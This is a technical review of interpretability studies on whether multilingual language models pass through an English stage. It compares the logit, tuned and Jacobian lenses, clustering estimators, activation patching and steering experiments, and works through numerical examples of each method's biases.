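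This makes it less likely that the frequent words in Gupta and colleagues' early-layer readouts are guesses by the model. Those words mostly disappeared under the logit lens. If their tuned lenses also had matrices close to the identity, removing the constant would make the frequent words disappear from the tuned lens readouts too. But they studied GPT2-XL, Pythia and Llama models, and the finding about the constant comes from Sonnet 4.5. The matrix may differ more from the identity in Pythia, where Belrose and colleagues found differences between layers that a constant can't correct. A direct test would be to remove the constant from Gupta and colleagues' lenses and count the frequent words again.

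### Longer names and early layers

All the intermediate steps in the comparison are single tokens. In a separate test on 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens recovered far fewer of the longer ones. For "photosynthesis", its closest readout was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues also tried a "template lens", which averages the model's vectors just before a given word and finds the direction that best separates them from the vectors before other words. It recovered long and short concepts about equally well, but like the tuned lens it sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate step. This supports Nanda's explanation, because the template lens is fitted quite differently from the tuned lens but also relies on correlations with the model's upcoming output.

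The Jacobian lens also gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* presents evidence that the model has already formed some concepts there that it could put into words. Its R-lens changes how gradients pass back through the layers, for instance by treating the normalization factor as fixed, so that fewer errors build up. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did so only in layer 14.

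"Sushi" and "Japan" are closely associated, so the early readout doesn't mean that the model had begun to answer the question. The study's removal experiment is stronger evidence. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens's direction for the intermediate step generally reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian or logit lens's direction. The exceptions were two smaller models, when the direction was removed only from the first half of the layers. A concept's absence from an early Jacobian lens readout therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

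*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that, in tests on open models, the Jacobian lens was better than other linear methods at finding slow features that are coupled to the output. This suggests that the lens may have more difficulty detecting an intermediate step that the model computes and uses up quickly.

### Replications on open models

The inventors of the Jacobian lens ran the three-way comparison on closed models. Most outside work compares their lens only with the logit lens, so the finding that the tuned lens came last has had less independent testing than the finding that the Jacobian lens can show intermediate steps.

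Nanda, who wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation, reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on 25 prompts. He also found the published comparison of the lenses persuasive. The small number of prompts is not a serious weakness, since Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 were enough to beat both other lenses. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the method to models that run the same layers several times. Measuring effects on the last pass gave poor readouts, but with a nearer target, changes along the lens's directions altered the models' answers in the predicted ways.

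*JLence*, a small reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters, tested the lenses on the question of which city is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st by layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranked it below 50,000th in the middle layers. But "Paris" is the answer, and it is also strongly associated with the Eiffel Tower itself. The intermediate step is "France", which the Jacobian lens ranked first at layer 6 of the smallest model and near the top in layers 25 to 40 of Gemma-2-9B. These results illustrate the effect, but they come from a single question and don't show how common it is.

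*JLence* also found that the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens at predicting the output from the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. In the 7B model, the Jacobian lens did better, agreeing with the model's top token 10.7 percent of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7 percent for the logit lens. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was generally the worst predictor, so even the ranking on output prediction varies between models.

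*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The score measured how highly each lens ranked the model's next token. The poor result is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' findings and is weak evidence about intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, which is more surprising because the method includes later positions. But the experiment did not include any problems with known intermediate steps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

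The same study shows that common tokens can distort such scores. In GPT-2, both lenses include a constant from the model's final step that has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing this constant worsened the logit lens's typical rank for the correct token at the first layer from 43 to 910, so much of the lens's apparent success there came from favouring common tokens.

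### A result that hardly depends on the lens

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave large open models meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. The filler often improved accuracy. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on problems like "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" rose from 54 to about 72 percent.

For sums of two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, they applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position and looked only at number tokens. The first number was clearest over the early filler dots and the second over later ones. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer, but when it answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared and the sum did not.

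Each of the three values was clearest with a Jacobian lens at the same layer and position as with the logit lens, and accuracies were within 2 percentage points, so this finding doesn't depend on which of the two lenses one uses. Agreement is easier to achieve here than in the six problem sets, because looking only at numbers removes competition from frequent words, and the comparison uses the places where the values are clearest. The comparison also doesn't include the tuned lens.

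The model uses what it stores at the dots. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of problems with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the stored attention data at the dots from the first problem into the second. With 100 dots, the first problem's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's output for the second problem. It became the model's answer in 13 percent of cases, so the dots carry only part of the information that determines the answer.

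## How far the apparent inner language depends on the measuring method

A model's latent language is the language to which most tokens decoded from its middle layers belong. Researchers have to estimate it because they cannot observe it. The estimate depends on the decoder, the scoring rule and the list of candidate languages as well as on the model. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* examines these effects by applying several estimators to the same vectors. It covers up to 12 models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 27 languages.

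### Estimates with and without decoding

Decoding estimators convert a vector into tokens and then estimate which language the tokens belong to. When the researchers know the answer in advance, they add up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the answer in each language, as Wendler and colleagues did. For ordinary text, they use the logit lens or the tuned lens to generate short continuations from a middle layer, then run these through GlotLID, a program that identifies languages.

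Another estimator, a Gaussian mixture model, decodes nothing. The researchers collected vectors from up to 100 texts per language and, at each layer, described each language's vectors as a cloud with a centre and a spread. The probability that a new vector $h$ belongs to language $\ell$ is then

$$q(\ell) = \frac{N_\ell(h)}{\sum_k N_k(h)}$$

where $N_\ell(h)$ is the density of that language's cloud at $h$. With two clouds of equal spread, a vector one standard deviation from the French centre and two from the English centre counts as 82 percent French.

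This estimator is poor at detecting an English stage because its clouds come from the same layer as the vector under test. Suppose every Chinese text passes through an English stage at layer 20. The Chinese cloud at that layer then consists of vectors in their English stage, so a new Chinese text will match it well. For example, suppose one entry of the vector encodes an English word and has a value of 1 for both English and Chinese texts. A second entry holds a trace of the input script, averaging 0 for English texts and 2 for Chinese ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A vector of (1, 2) is at the centre of the Chinese cloud and four standard deviations from the centre of the English one, so the estimator gives Chinese a probability of 99.97 percent. A logit lens that reads only the first entry shows the English word. Both results are correct, because the estimator measures which language's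 texts produce similar vectors at that layer, while the lens measures which word the vector encodes.

### Where the estimators agree and conflict

The tests with known answers used copying prompts, cloze prompts and 16,146 translation prompts in nine languages. The open-ended tests used 882 exam questions in ten non-English languages and took vectors from the middle of each question. The researchers averaged the results over two windows of the model's depth, 50 to 75 percent and 75 to 100 percent.

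| Estimator | Result in the second half of the layers |
|---|---|
| Logit lens, known answers | English competes strongly in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus |
| Logit lens, free continuations | Substantially more English than with known answers |
| Tuned lens, free continuations | Mostly the language of the question |
| Clouds | More of the question's language and less English than the logit lens, especially from 50 to 75 percent |

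The order of the models in the first row matches their scores on a multilingual exam, where Llama-2-7B got 27.7 percent, Aya-23-8B 40.1 and Apertus-8B 53.1. The logit lens and the clouds conflicted most for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, where the continuations still contained a lot of English in layers where the clouds already favoured the question's language.

In Aya-23, however, the share of vectors that best matched the English cloud rose markedly for a stretch of layers and then fell again. Llama-2's mismatches included both English and other languages, while Apertus's were almost entirely to other languages. The Aya-23 result is useful evidence because the estimator doesn't use the unembedding and would tend to miss an English stage. But the researchers fitted the clouds on ordinary sentences and tested them on exam questions, so some vectors may have matched the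 English cloud best only because none of the clouds matched them well.

One result suggests that the clouds are not very reliable either. Even in Apertus's late layers, a language that was neither English nor the question's language could get more probability than the question's language. The model's input is in the question's language and its output is about to be as well, so the third language is more likely to be an estimator error than a hidden step.

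High confidence in one language doesn't help to decide between the methods. The researchers followed Apertus through ten checkpoints, from 210 billion to about 4 trillion tokens of training. After the first 40 percent of training, the clouds and the logit lens each assigned about 90 percent of the probability to one language in late layers, yet agreement between them stayed low throughout. Neither the subject of the questions nor instruction tuning made much difference. The researchers had expected instruction tuning to increase the share of English, since instruction data is often less multilingual.

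*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* concludes that the estimators capture different aspects of multilingual processing and that none of them directly reveals a single internal language. This conclusion is well supported as a claim about the size of the English share, but it is weaker as an argument against an English stage. The two methods that found less English, the tuned lens and the clouds, are also the two that could hide such a stage. The study includes no interventions that could show which estimate is closer to what the model uses.

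### Lenses fitted on different languages

In a more controlled experiment, He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, kept the vector and the type of lens the same and changed only the text on which they fitted a Jacobian lens. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the lens fitted on English text decoded a vector from layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B as "London", while the lens fitted on Chinese text decoded the same vector as 伦敦, the Chinese name for London.

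This can happen even if the vector holds only the idea of the city. Strengthening that idea makes the model more likely to write "London" in English text and 伦敦 in Chinese text. Suppose it raises the score of the word in the text's own language by 2 points and leaves the other word's score unchanged. A lens fitted on English then gives "London" 88 percent, a lens fitted on Chinese gives 伦敦 88 percent, and a lens fitted on equal amounts of both gives each word 50 percent.

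He and colleagues compared the lenses on 80 prompts (90 for English and German), at four later layers of each model. They fitted each lens on 100 texts. The table shows how often two lenses ranked different tokens first, from the earliest tested layer to the latest.

| Model | Fitting texts compared | Different top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese | 100%, 85%, 66%, 64% |
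| Ministral-3-8B | two sets of English texts | 8%, 1%, 1%, 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | two sets of Chinese texts | 10%, 6%, 2%, 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 80%, 66%, 51%, 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German | 80%, 78%, 50%, 29% |

In Ministral, the refits within one language rule out random variation between fitting texts as the main cause. The German comparison shows that the effect doesn't require two different scripts. The type of lens mattered about as much as the language of the fitting texts. In Qwen, a Jacobian lens and a regression-based lens related to the tuned lens disagreed on 49 to 92 percent of prompts when both were fitted on the same English texts.

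Two different top tokens can still belong to the same language, so He and colleagues also counted scripts. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This figure is less secure than the ones for Ministral. The split became less frequent with 300 fitting texts, although the lenses disagreed about the top token almost as often as before, and they did not refit the Qwen lenses within one language. The split did not appear on control prompts where both languages should give the same token, such as a digit.

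To test whether the English and Chinese lenses were detecting the same content in different languages, He and colleagues broke each token's row in the unembedding into a small set of features that many tokens share. In the London example, one feature contributed most to the scores of both "London" and 伦敦. Across all cases where the two lenses produced different tokens, both tokens had the same top contributing feature 44 percent of the time for Qwen and about 60 percent for Ministral. In many cases, then, the lenses found related content but produced words for it in different languages. This fits the account of Wendler and colleagues, in which the middle layers work with concepts.

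The logit lens isn't fitted on any text, so the experiment doesn't directly affect the original Llama-2 results, but it limits how much a Jacobian lens can confirm them. Gurnee and colleagues took English tokens decoded from a Chinese prompt as evidence that the intermediate computation was in English. A lens fitted mostly on English text could produce those tokens from a vector that isn't specific to any language.

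### Tokens with longer vectors

Another objection applies to the logit lens itself. A token's score is the dot product of the normalized vector $h$ and the token's row $u_t$ in the unembedding, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{score}_t = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert u_t \rVert \cos(h, u_t)$$

The length of $h$ is the same for every token, but the length of $u_t$ varies, so a token with a long row can score highest even when another token's row points closer to the direction of $h$. Suppose $h$ has length 10, the row for "flower" has length 2 and the row for 花 has length 1.2.

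| Layer | Cosine ("flower" / 花) | Scores | Logit lens | With scores divided by row length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.35 / 0.35 | 7.0 / 4.2 | 94% / 6% | 50% / 50% |
| Later | 0.30 / 0.40 | 6.0 / 4.8 | 77% / 23% | 27% / 73% |
| Last | 0.30 / 0.60 | 6.0 / 7.2 | 23% / 77% | 5% / 95% |

In the middle layer, the vector is equally close to both words, yet the logit lens shows almost only English. The readout moves from English to Chinese as the angles change, even though the row lengths stay fixed. A fixed bias can therefore produce an English stage that comes and goes, so the temporary nature of that stage is not a reason to dismiss the objection.

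Nanda made a version of this objection about the Jacobian lens. He expects the tokens for the same word in two languages to have similar rows that differ mainly by a direction for the language. English rows may be slightly longer because English tokens are more common. Their scores would then vary more, which would make English tokens more likely to appear in a list of top tokens.

A small difference in row length can greatly change such a list. Suppose the scores of Chinese tokens are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If English rows are 10 percent longer but otherwise similar, English scores have a standard deviation of 1.1. About 3 in 100,000 Chinese tokens and 14 in 100,000 English tokens then score above 4, so an English token is more than four times as likely to score that high. Nanda still thinks the evidence overall suggests that English is the model's default.

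In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured row lengths while studying why models sometimes insert words from the wrong language into their answers. They took the longest 5 percent of rows in each model's vocabulary and calculated what share of each group's tokens had rows in that set. If length were unrelated to script, each share would be close to 5 percent.

| Model | Latin script | Chinese and Japanese | Most other scripts |
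|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.5% | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.0% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures make the objection plausible for languages such as Arabic and Hindi, whose tokens rarely have the longest rows, but they support it much less for Chinese. The difference between Latin script and Chinese or Japanese is small in Llama-3.1 and reversed in Qwen3-8B, where any effect of row length would favour Chinese. The table doesn't include Llama-2, the model behind the original claim, and it groups English with French, Spanish and every other language in Latin script. The longest 5 percent of rows may also not be representative of the rest.

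Zhang and colleagues say that row length explains only some of the mistakes. It can't explain why models confuse English with Chinese, since both have many long rows, or why they confuse two languages that both have short rows. In one example from Qwen3-8B, dividing the scores by row length removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. These findings concern the model's final output, where the vector and the unembedding are in the same coordinates. Length could matter more in the middle layers, because the cosines there may differ less.

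### Words in several pieces and shared scripts

English words are more often single tokens than words in most other languages, which may give them an advantage in logit lens readouts whether or not the model has an inner language. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that models give a string significantly more probability if it is a single token than if it is split, and that the effect grows during training. The experiments mostly used small models trained on English, so the size of the effect across languages is uncertain.

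Counting every token that could begin a word reduces this problem, but a shared beginning such as "fl" counts towards both the English "flower" and the French "fleur". Wendler and colleagues removed words with shared beginnings, but *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* kept them. Some of the apparent English it found for French, Spanish and other languages in Latin script could therefore come from the beginnings of words in those languages.

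For some comparisons, the study also rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 across the candidate languages. If the English word has a probability of 0.002 and the Chinese word 0.001, the rescaled figures are 67 and 33 percent, although 99.7 percent of the probability belongs to neither word. Trinley and colleagues avoided such cases with a threshold of 0.1, but a threshold makes a word that rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.2 seem to appear suddenly.

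Latin letters are also weak evidence of English. In *The Latin Substrate* (2026), Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B to rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Between layers 20 and 40, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell the Malayalam word "kaduva" in Latin letters. A method that counts Latin letters as English would wrongly record an English stage here. *RomanLens* (2025) had already reported such romanized forms in translation and other word tasks. Gurgurov and colleagues found them more often when the task was to change the script.

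Whether such a pattern is visible can depend on the model. Gurgurov and colleagues used Llama-2 for this example because it has single tokens for Devanagari characters. Llama-3 splits these characters into bytes, so its readouts are too fragmented to interpret in the same way.

Scripts also differ greatly in their share of the vocabulary, which sets a baseline for readouts. Zhang and colleagues count 94,666 Latin-script tokens and 27,658 Chinese or Japanese tokens among Qwen3's 151,936. Tokens chosen at random would therefore be 62 percent Latin and 18 percent Chinese or Japanese. Readouts from early layers are often close to noise, so one should expect most of their tokens to be Latin.

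### Judging whole words

In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid ambiguous tokens by identifying the language of whole words. As a model wrote its answer, they recorded the logit lens's top token at every position and layer. They then joined each layer's tokens into words, ran a language identifier on each word and averaged the results. The test questions were in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

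In Qwen-3-32B, English led until about layer 55, when the language of the question overtook it. In Qwen-3-8B, English dominated most layers, and only French partly recovered, after layer 25. In BLOOM-7.1B, which has a more multilingual background, English stayed below 10 percent throughout.

The Qwen models often answered in English, so their results are weaker evidence for an English stage than they appear. When the whole prompt was in one language, only 45 percent of Qwen-3-32B's answers to the general-knowledge questions were in that language, even with English prompts included in the average. When the instructions were in English and the question was not, the figure was 8 percent. If the answer ends up in English, English in the middle layers is simply an early view of the output. Separating the answers by the language they were written in would show whether English also comes first when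 the answer is in Arabic or Japanese.

BLOOM's lack of English is equally hard to interpret. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of BLOOM's layers, the logit lens often returns the input token. When a model writes Arabic, that token is the Arabic one it has just written, so the high Arabic scores in the early layers may only reflect the input. Joining pieces from neighbouring positions can also create words that the model never represented, because each piece is a separate prediction.

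Tamo and colleagues added a measurement that doesn't use the unembedding. They averaged each prompt's vectors and compared the averages for the same prompt in English and in another language. In layers 6 to 55 of Qwen-3-32B, the cosine similarity was near 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. This suggests that the languages share a space, but not that the space is specifically English. Cosines this high can also arise if all vectors have a large component in common. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 even though their last two entries are orthogonal. Comparing unrelated prompts in the same way would show how much of the similarity comes from meaning.

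They then trained only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B to answer in the language of the question. With English instructions, the share of answers in the right language rose from 8 to over 99 percent, and accuracy rose from 61 to 74 percent. Because the earlier layers were frozen, a given prompt still produces the same middle-layer vectors. Vectors that had led to English answers can now lead to Arabic or Japanese ones, so an English readout in those layers doesn't determine the language of the answer.

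### English from a neutral vector

A logit lens can produce English readouts from vectors that contain nothing specifically English, which casts doubt on the existence of an English stage. This could happen because the unembedding rows differ in length, because the lens was fitted on English text, or because a concept happens to lie closer to the English row than to the Chinese one. Even if one of these explanations is right, the vector already has some information about the concept when the correct translation appears, though not necessarily in English. A general preference for English tokens would favour "the" or "house" as much as "flower", so it can't by itself explain why the correct word appears.

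Problems with split words and scripts are less serious in the best-controlled case, where Llama-2 translates from French to Chinese. Both "flower" and 花 are single tokens with no shared prefix, and the romanized form of 花, "hua", does not resemble "flower". When the answer is in French or German, shared prefixes could make some English appear where there is none, and romanized words could do the same in studies that count only scripts. Otherwise, these problems mainly change how large the English share appears.

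It is less certain where the English stage occurs than that it exists. In the table of row lengths, the vector is already closer to 花 at the later layer, but the logit lens ranks "flower" first until the last layer. The layer at which Chinese overtakes English therefore depends partly on the lengths of the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. Repeating the Llama-2 measurements with each score divided by its row length would show how much the lengths matter. If "flower" still led in the middle layers, length could not be the reason, although the vector might represent a concept that is closer to the English word than to the Chinese one.

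## Interventions that test the claim of an English stage

Suppose Llama-2 translates the French "fleur" into 花 and its middle layers decode to "flower". Three hypotheses could explain this. Under literal translation, the model represents the English word and then translates it into Chinese. Under a shared concept space, it represents the idea of a flower, which lies closer to "flower" than to 花. Under separate processing, it has different representations of a flower for different languages and learns to convert between them. The hypotheses predict different results when a researcher changes the model's internal vectors.

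| Hypothesis | Averaging a word's vectors over several languages | Steering a Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal translation | Works, because each vector contains the same English word | English vectors work best |
| Shared concept space | Works, because each vector contains the same concept | Vectors from any language work, perhaps with English somewhat ahead |
| Separate processing | Fails, because the vectors have little in common | Chinese vectors work best |

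These experiments are better at ruling out separate processing than at distinguishing literal translation from a shared concept space, because those two would produce similar results.

### Moving a concept between languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether a model can change a concept and a language independently. Four of the five researchers also worked on the original Llama-2 study. They gave Llama-2 7B 200 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asked for the German word for "book" to be translated into Italian, and the second asked for the French word for "lemon" to be translated into Chinese. For each pair, they copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

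When the copied vector came from layers 0 to 11, the model still wrote 柠檬, Chinese for "lemon". With a vector from layers 12 to 16, it tended to write "limone", Italian for "lemon", and with one from later layers, it wrote "libro", Italian for "book". The last position therefore seems to acquire the output language around layer 12 and the concept around layer 16. Between those layers, the copied vector changes the language, but the model still takes the concept from the word in its own prompt.

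This order matters for the tuned lens, which can reliably turn "flower" into 花 only if the middle-layer vector already encodes the answer's language. Dumas and colleagues found that it does in Llama-2 7B, at least when the language is Italian, so a tuned lens could hide an English word by translating it as soon as it appeared.

The order of language and concept isn't universal. The gap between them was smaller in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. Dumas and colleagues cite a parallel study of factual recall that found the reverse order.

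The model could still process language pairs separately even though language and concept arrive at different layers. For example, it could first select Italian and then apply a route that leads only from German to Italian. To test this, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the word being translated. They averaged vectors for the same concept from prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs, then replaced the French word's vector with that average at a chosen layer and every later layer.

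If each vector is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging leaves the concept part at full strength. If the five language parts each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their average has length 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the averaged vector represents the concept more cleanly than any of the original vectors. But if the five languages had unrelated representations of a book, each would enter the average at a fifth of its strength, and a route from French to Chinese would receive little usable input.

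The average gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than a vector from a single language did, as long as the patch began by layer 15. Averaging over five different sets of examples for the same pair of languages did not raise the probability, so the improvement comes from combining languages rather than from averaging itself. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. For example, the German "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, but the Spanish "castillo" can't mean a lock, so an average of the two would lean towards the meaning "castle".

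The improvement also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and the more multilingual Aya 23 8B. The researchers also inserted averaged vectors into prompts that asked for a definition. Llama 2 7B wrote definitions about as close to the dictionary's as when it saw the word itself, or slightly closer. The averaged vector evidently contains enough of the word's meaning for the model to write a definition as well as choose a single word.

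These results are strong evidence against the view that the model processes simple nouns fully separately in each language. They are weaker evidence for concepts that belong to no language, which Dumas and colleagues also take them to support. If the model translated each of the five words into "book" as it read them, all five vectors would contain the same English word, and the equation would make the same prediction with a vector for "book" in place of $z_C$. The lack of English among the five input languages doesn't rule this out, because the model would supply the English itself.

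### The same word in another script

*RomanLens* applied the same kind of patching to languages that don't use Latin letters. The researchers took a Hindi word, written either in its native script or in Latin letters, and patched its vectors into a prompt for translating from Malayalam to Italian. The probability of the Hindi word's meaning appearing in Italian was almost the same in both cases, with a KL divergence below 0.01. Averaging over several Indian languages gave a similar result. So in Gemma 2 9B, the vector that the rest of the model uses for translation depends very little on the script of the input.

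The study's other claim, that romanized spellings form a bridge between concepts and native scripts on the way to the output, rests on the logit lens. The researchers looked for romanized pieces of the answer with a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers, and found them in six of seven languages, with Chinese the exception. Like Wendler and colleagues, they avoided the tuned lens. The patching experiment changed the script of the input, so it can't show whether a romanized spelling near the end of the model affects the output. Removing such a spelling and checking whether the native word still appears would test that directly.

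One objection to the English stage is that the apparent English is really romanized spelling. This is unlikely to explain much of the English at the first token of the answer, especially in Chinese. Most studies of English readouts measure at that token, where romanized tokens passed the threshold in at most about 1 percent of cases in most languages. The figure reached 20 percent only towards the end of a word.

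### Similar vectors and shared circuits

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a model maps languages, code, arithmetic and images into one space, which its dominant language helps make readable. They first compared the vectors of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations. They subtracted the average similarity of sentences that weren't translations, a control missing from the comparison in *LINGUAMAP*. Translations were still more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

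Translations also had similar vectors in BLOOM, which has no dominant language. When Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to BLOOM, no language clearly led in the middle layers, and the top tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. So translations can have similar vectors even when a model's middle layers don't decode to English. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, English text decoded to Chinese tokens before the output returned to English. All three cases are fairly easy to explain if the models have a shared space that the logit lens decodes into whichever language dominates the training data.

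Similarity alone isn't evidence that the model uses the shared space, so Wu and colleagues also used English to change the vectors. They report predictable effects on outputs for other languages and kinds of data. As with the averaging experiment, the same effects would occur if the model translated everything into English.

Other researchers have compared circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour, across languages. According to Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the same prompt in three languages and found similar circuits for each. *The Same but Different* reports evidence that models use the same circuit for English and Chinese where the two grammars work the same way.

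*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also found consistent circuits for equivalent questions in different languages, and showed that changing a small set of language features in the final layers was enough to change the output language. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* studied models that switch language by mistake and described a similar division, in which one process maintains the target language and another represents meaning. If a few late features can redirect an answer from one language to another, the earlier layers can't be computing each language in complete isolation. But we would also expect a late change of language if the model had an English word and translated it at the end.

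### Steering with English and native vectors

Steering is more likely to detect something specifically English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, 2025) tested whether a vector made from English sentences can change the topic of a Dutch, French, German or Mandarin sentence. For a topic such as love, they subtracted the model's average vector on sentences about hate from its average on sentences about love. They then added the difference at a middle layer and used a second vector to push the output towards the desired language. The test covered 72 words, with ten sentences and ten prompts per word in each language. Steering counted as successful if the target word appeared and the text didn't become incoherent or repetitive.

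English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors made from the language of the output. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from all languages would work about equally well if the concept space were universal, and they conclude that the models choose their content words in a space centred on English.

The result is hard to reconcile with separate processing, which predicts that native vectors should work better. But unequal performance doesn't rule out a shared concept space, because models may form a clearer concept from English sentences. Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Two vectors would have a cosine of 0.8 if the English one pointed exactly along a shared direction for love and the German one also had an unrelated, perpendicular part 0.75 times as long as its part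 along that direction. If both vectors had the same length, the English one would push the model 25 percent further towards love, although nothing in it is specific to English.

Such a difference could arise because the models saw far more English in training and split English words into fewer tokens. On the study's word list, Mixtral needed an average of 1.3 tokens for an English word and 3.5 for a Mandarin one. A fairer comparison would match the vectors by how well each separates sentences about the topic from other sentences in its own language. If English vectors still performed better, the argument for an English-centred space would be stronger.

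The size of the English advantage is also uncertain. Schut and colleagues describe Wu and colleagues' steering results as showing that English works only about as well as the target language, or slightly better. The larger the advantage, the more it favors literal translation over a shared space that English represents most clearly.

### Differences between models

Schut and colleagues also had each model write 720 sentences and counted how often an English equivalent of a word appeared in the logit lens readouts before the model wrote the word itself. The shares for Mandarin were as follows.

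| Model | Words with an English equivalent in the readouts |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

The order broadly follows the variety of languages in each model's training data, from Gemma with the least to Aya with the most. However, Mixtral and Llama differed even on French and German, which are well represented in the training data of both. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on English, but Mixtral is smaller than Llama only in the number of parameters it uses for each token. It has more parameters in total.

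Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Aya and Llama, function words such as prepositions and articles rarely did. If the model translated whole sentences literally from English, it would need the function words in English too, so this counts against the simplest version of the English-stage claim. The model could still be choosing the main content words in English and adding the grammar directly in the target language.

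Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found a clearer effect of model size. They gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages and compared the decoded probabilities of the English answers with those of the answers in the question's language. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and 9B, the English answers had higher probability, whereas in Gemma 27B the answers in the question's language did from layer 22 on. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, however, the 70B models behaved much like the 7B and 8B ones.

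Lim and colleagues then steered the models towards English. For each language, they calculated the average difference between the vectors for 50 questions in English and the same questions in that language, and added it at the last token of new questions. Gemma 2B's accuracy rose as they increased the strength to two or three times this difference, and fell when they steered in the opposite direction. Larger models gained less. In Qwen 32B, steering made answers more consistent with the English ones on two datasets but sometimes reduced accuracy.

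The answers were letters such as A or B, so the model didn't need to translate anything back after the push towards English. The gain in small models is therefore fairly good evidence that they solve these problems better in the state that an English question puts them in. But it doesn't show that they enter this state on their own when the question is in Swahili. If they did, adding the difference should have helped less. The weaker effect in larger models could mean that they process languages more separately, but Lim and colleagues also point out that these models have less room to improve.

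### Swapping "big" for "long"

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to intervene more directly. In a Chinese prompt with the answer 大 ("big"), they swapped the strengths of the directions for the English words "big" and "long", as they had done with "spider" and "ant". The model then answered 长 ("long"), so the content changed as predicted and the answer stayed in Chinese.

It is tempting to conclude that the model reasoned in English and then translated. But the swap changes the vector by

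$$h_{\text{new}} - h = (c_{\text{big}} - c_{\text{long}})(v_{\text{long}} - v_{\text{big}})$$

where the $c$ values are the two amounts and the $v$ vectors are the two directions. Anything that the two directions have in common cancels out in the second bracket, and that includes a component for English.

Suppose a model's vectors have three components, which represent the concept "big", the concept "long" and the English language. The direction for the word "big" is (1, 0, 1) and the direction for the word "long" is (0, 1, 1). If the model's current vector is (3, 0, 0), it contains the concept "big" and no English. The calculated amounts of the two word directions are 2 for "big" and −1 for "long", so swapping them adds 3 × (−1, 1, 0). The new vector is (0, 3, 0), which contains the concept "long" and still no English. The intervention works perfectly even though English plays no part in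 the computation.

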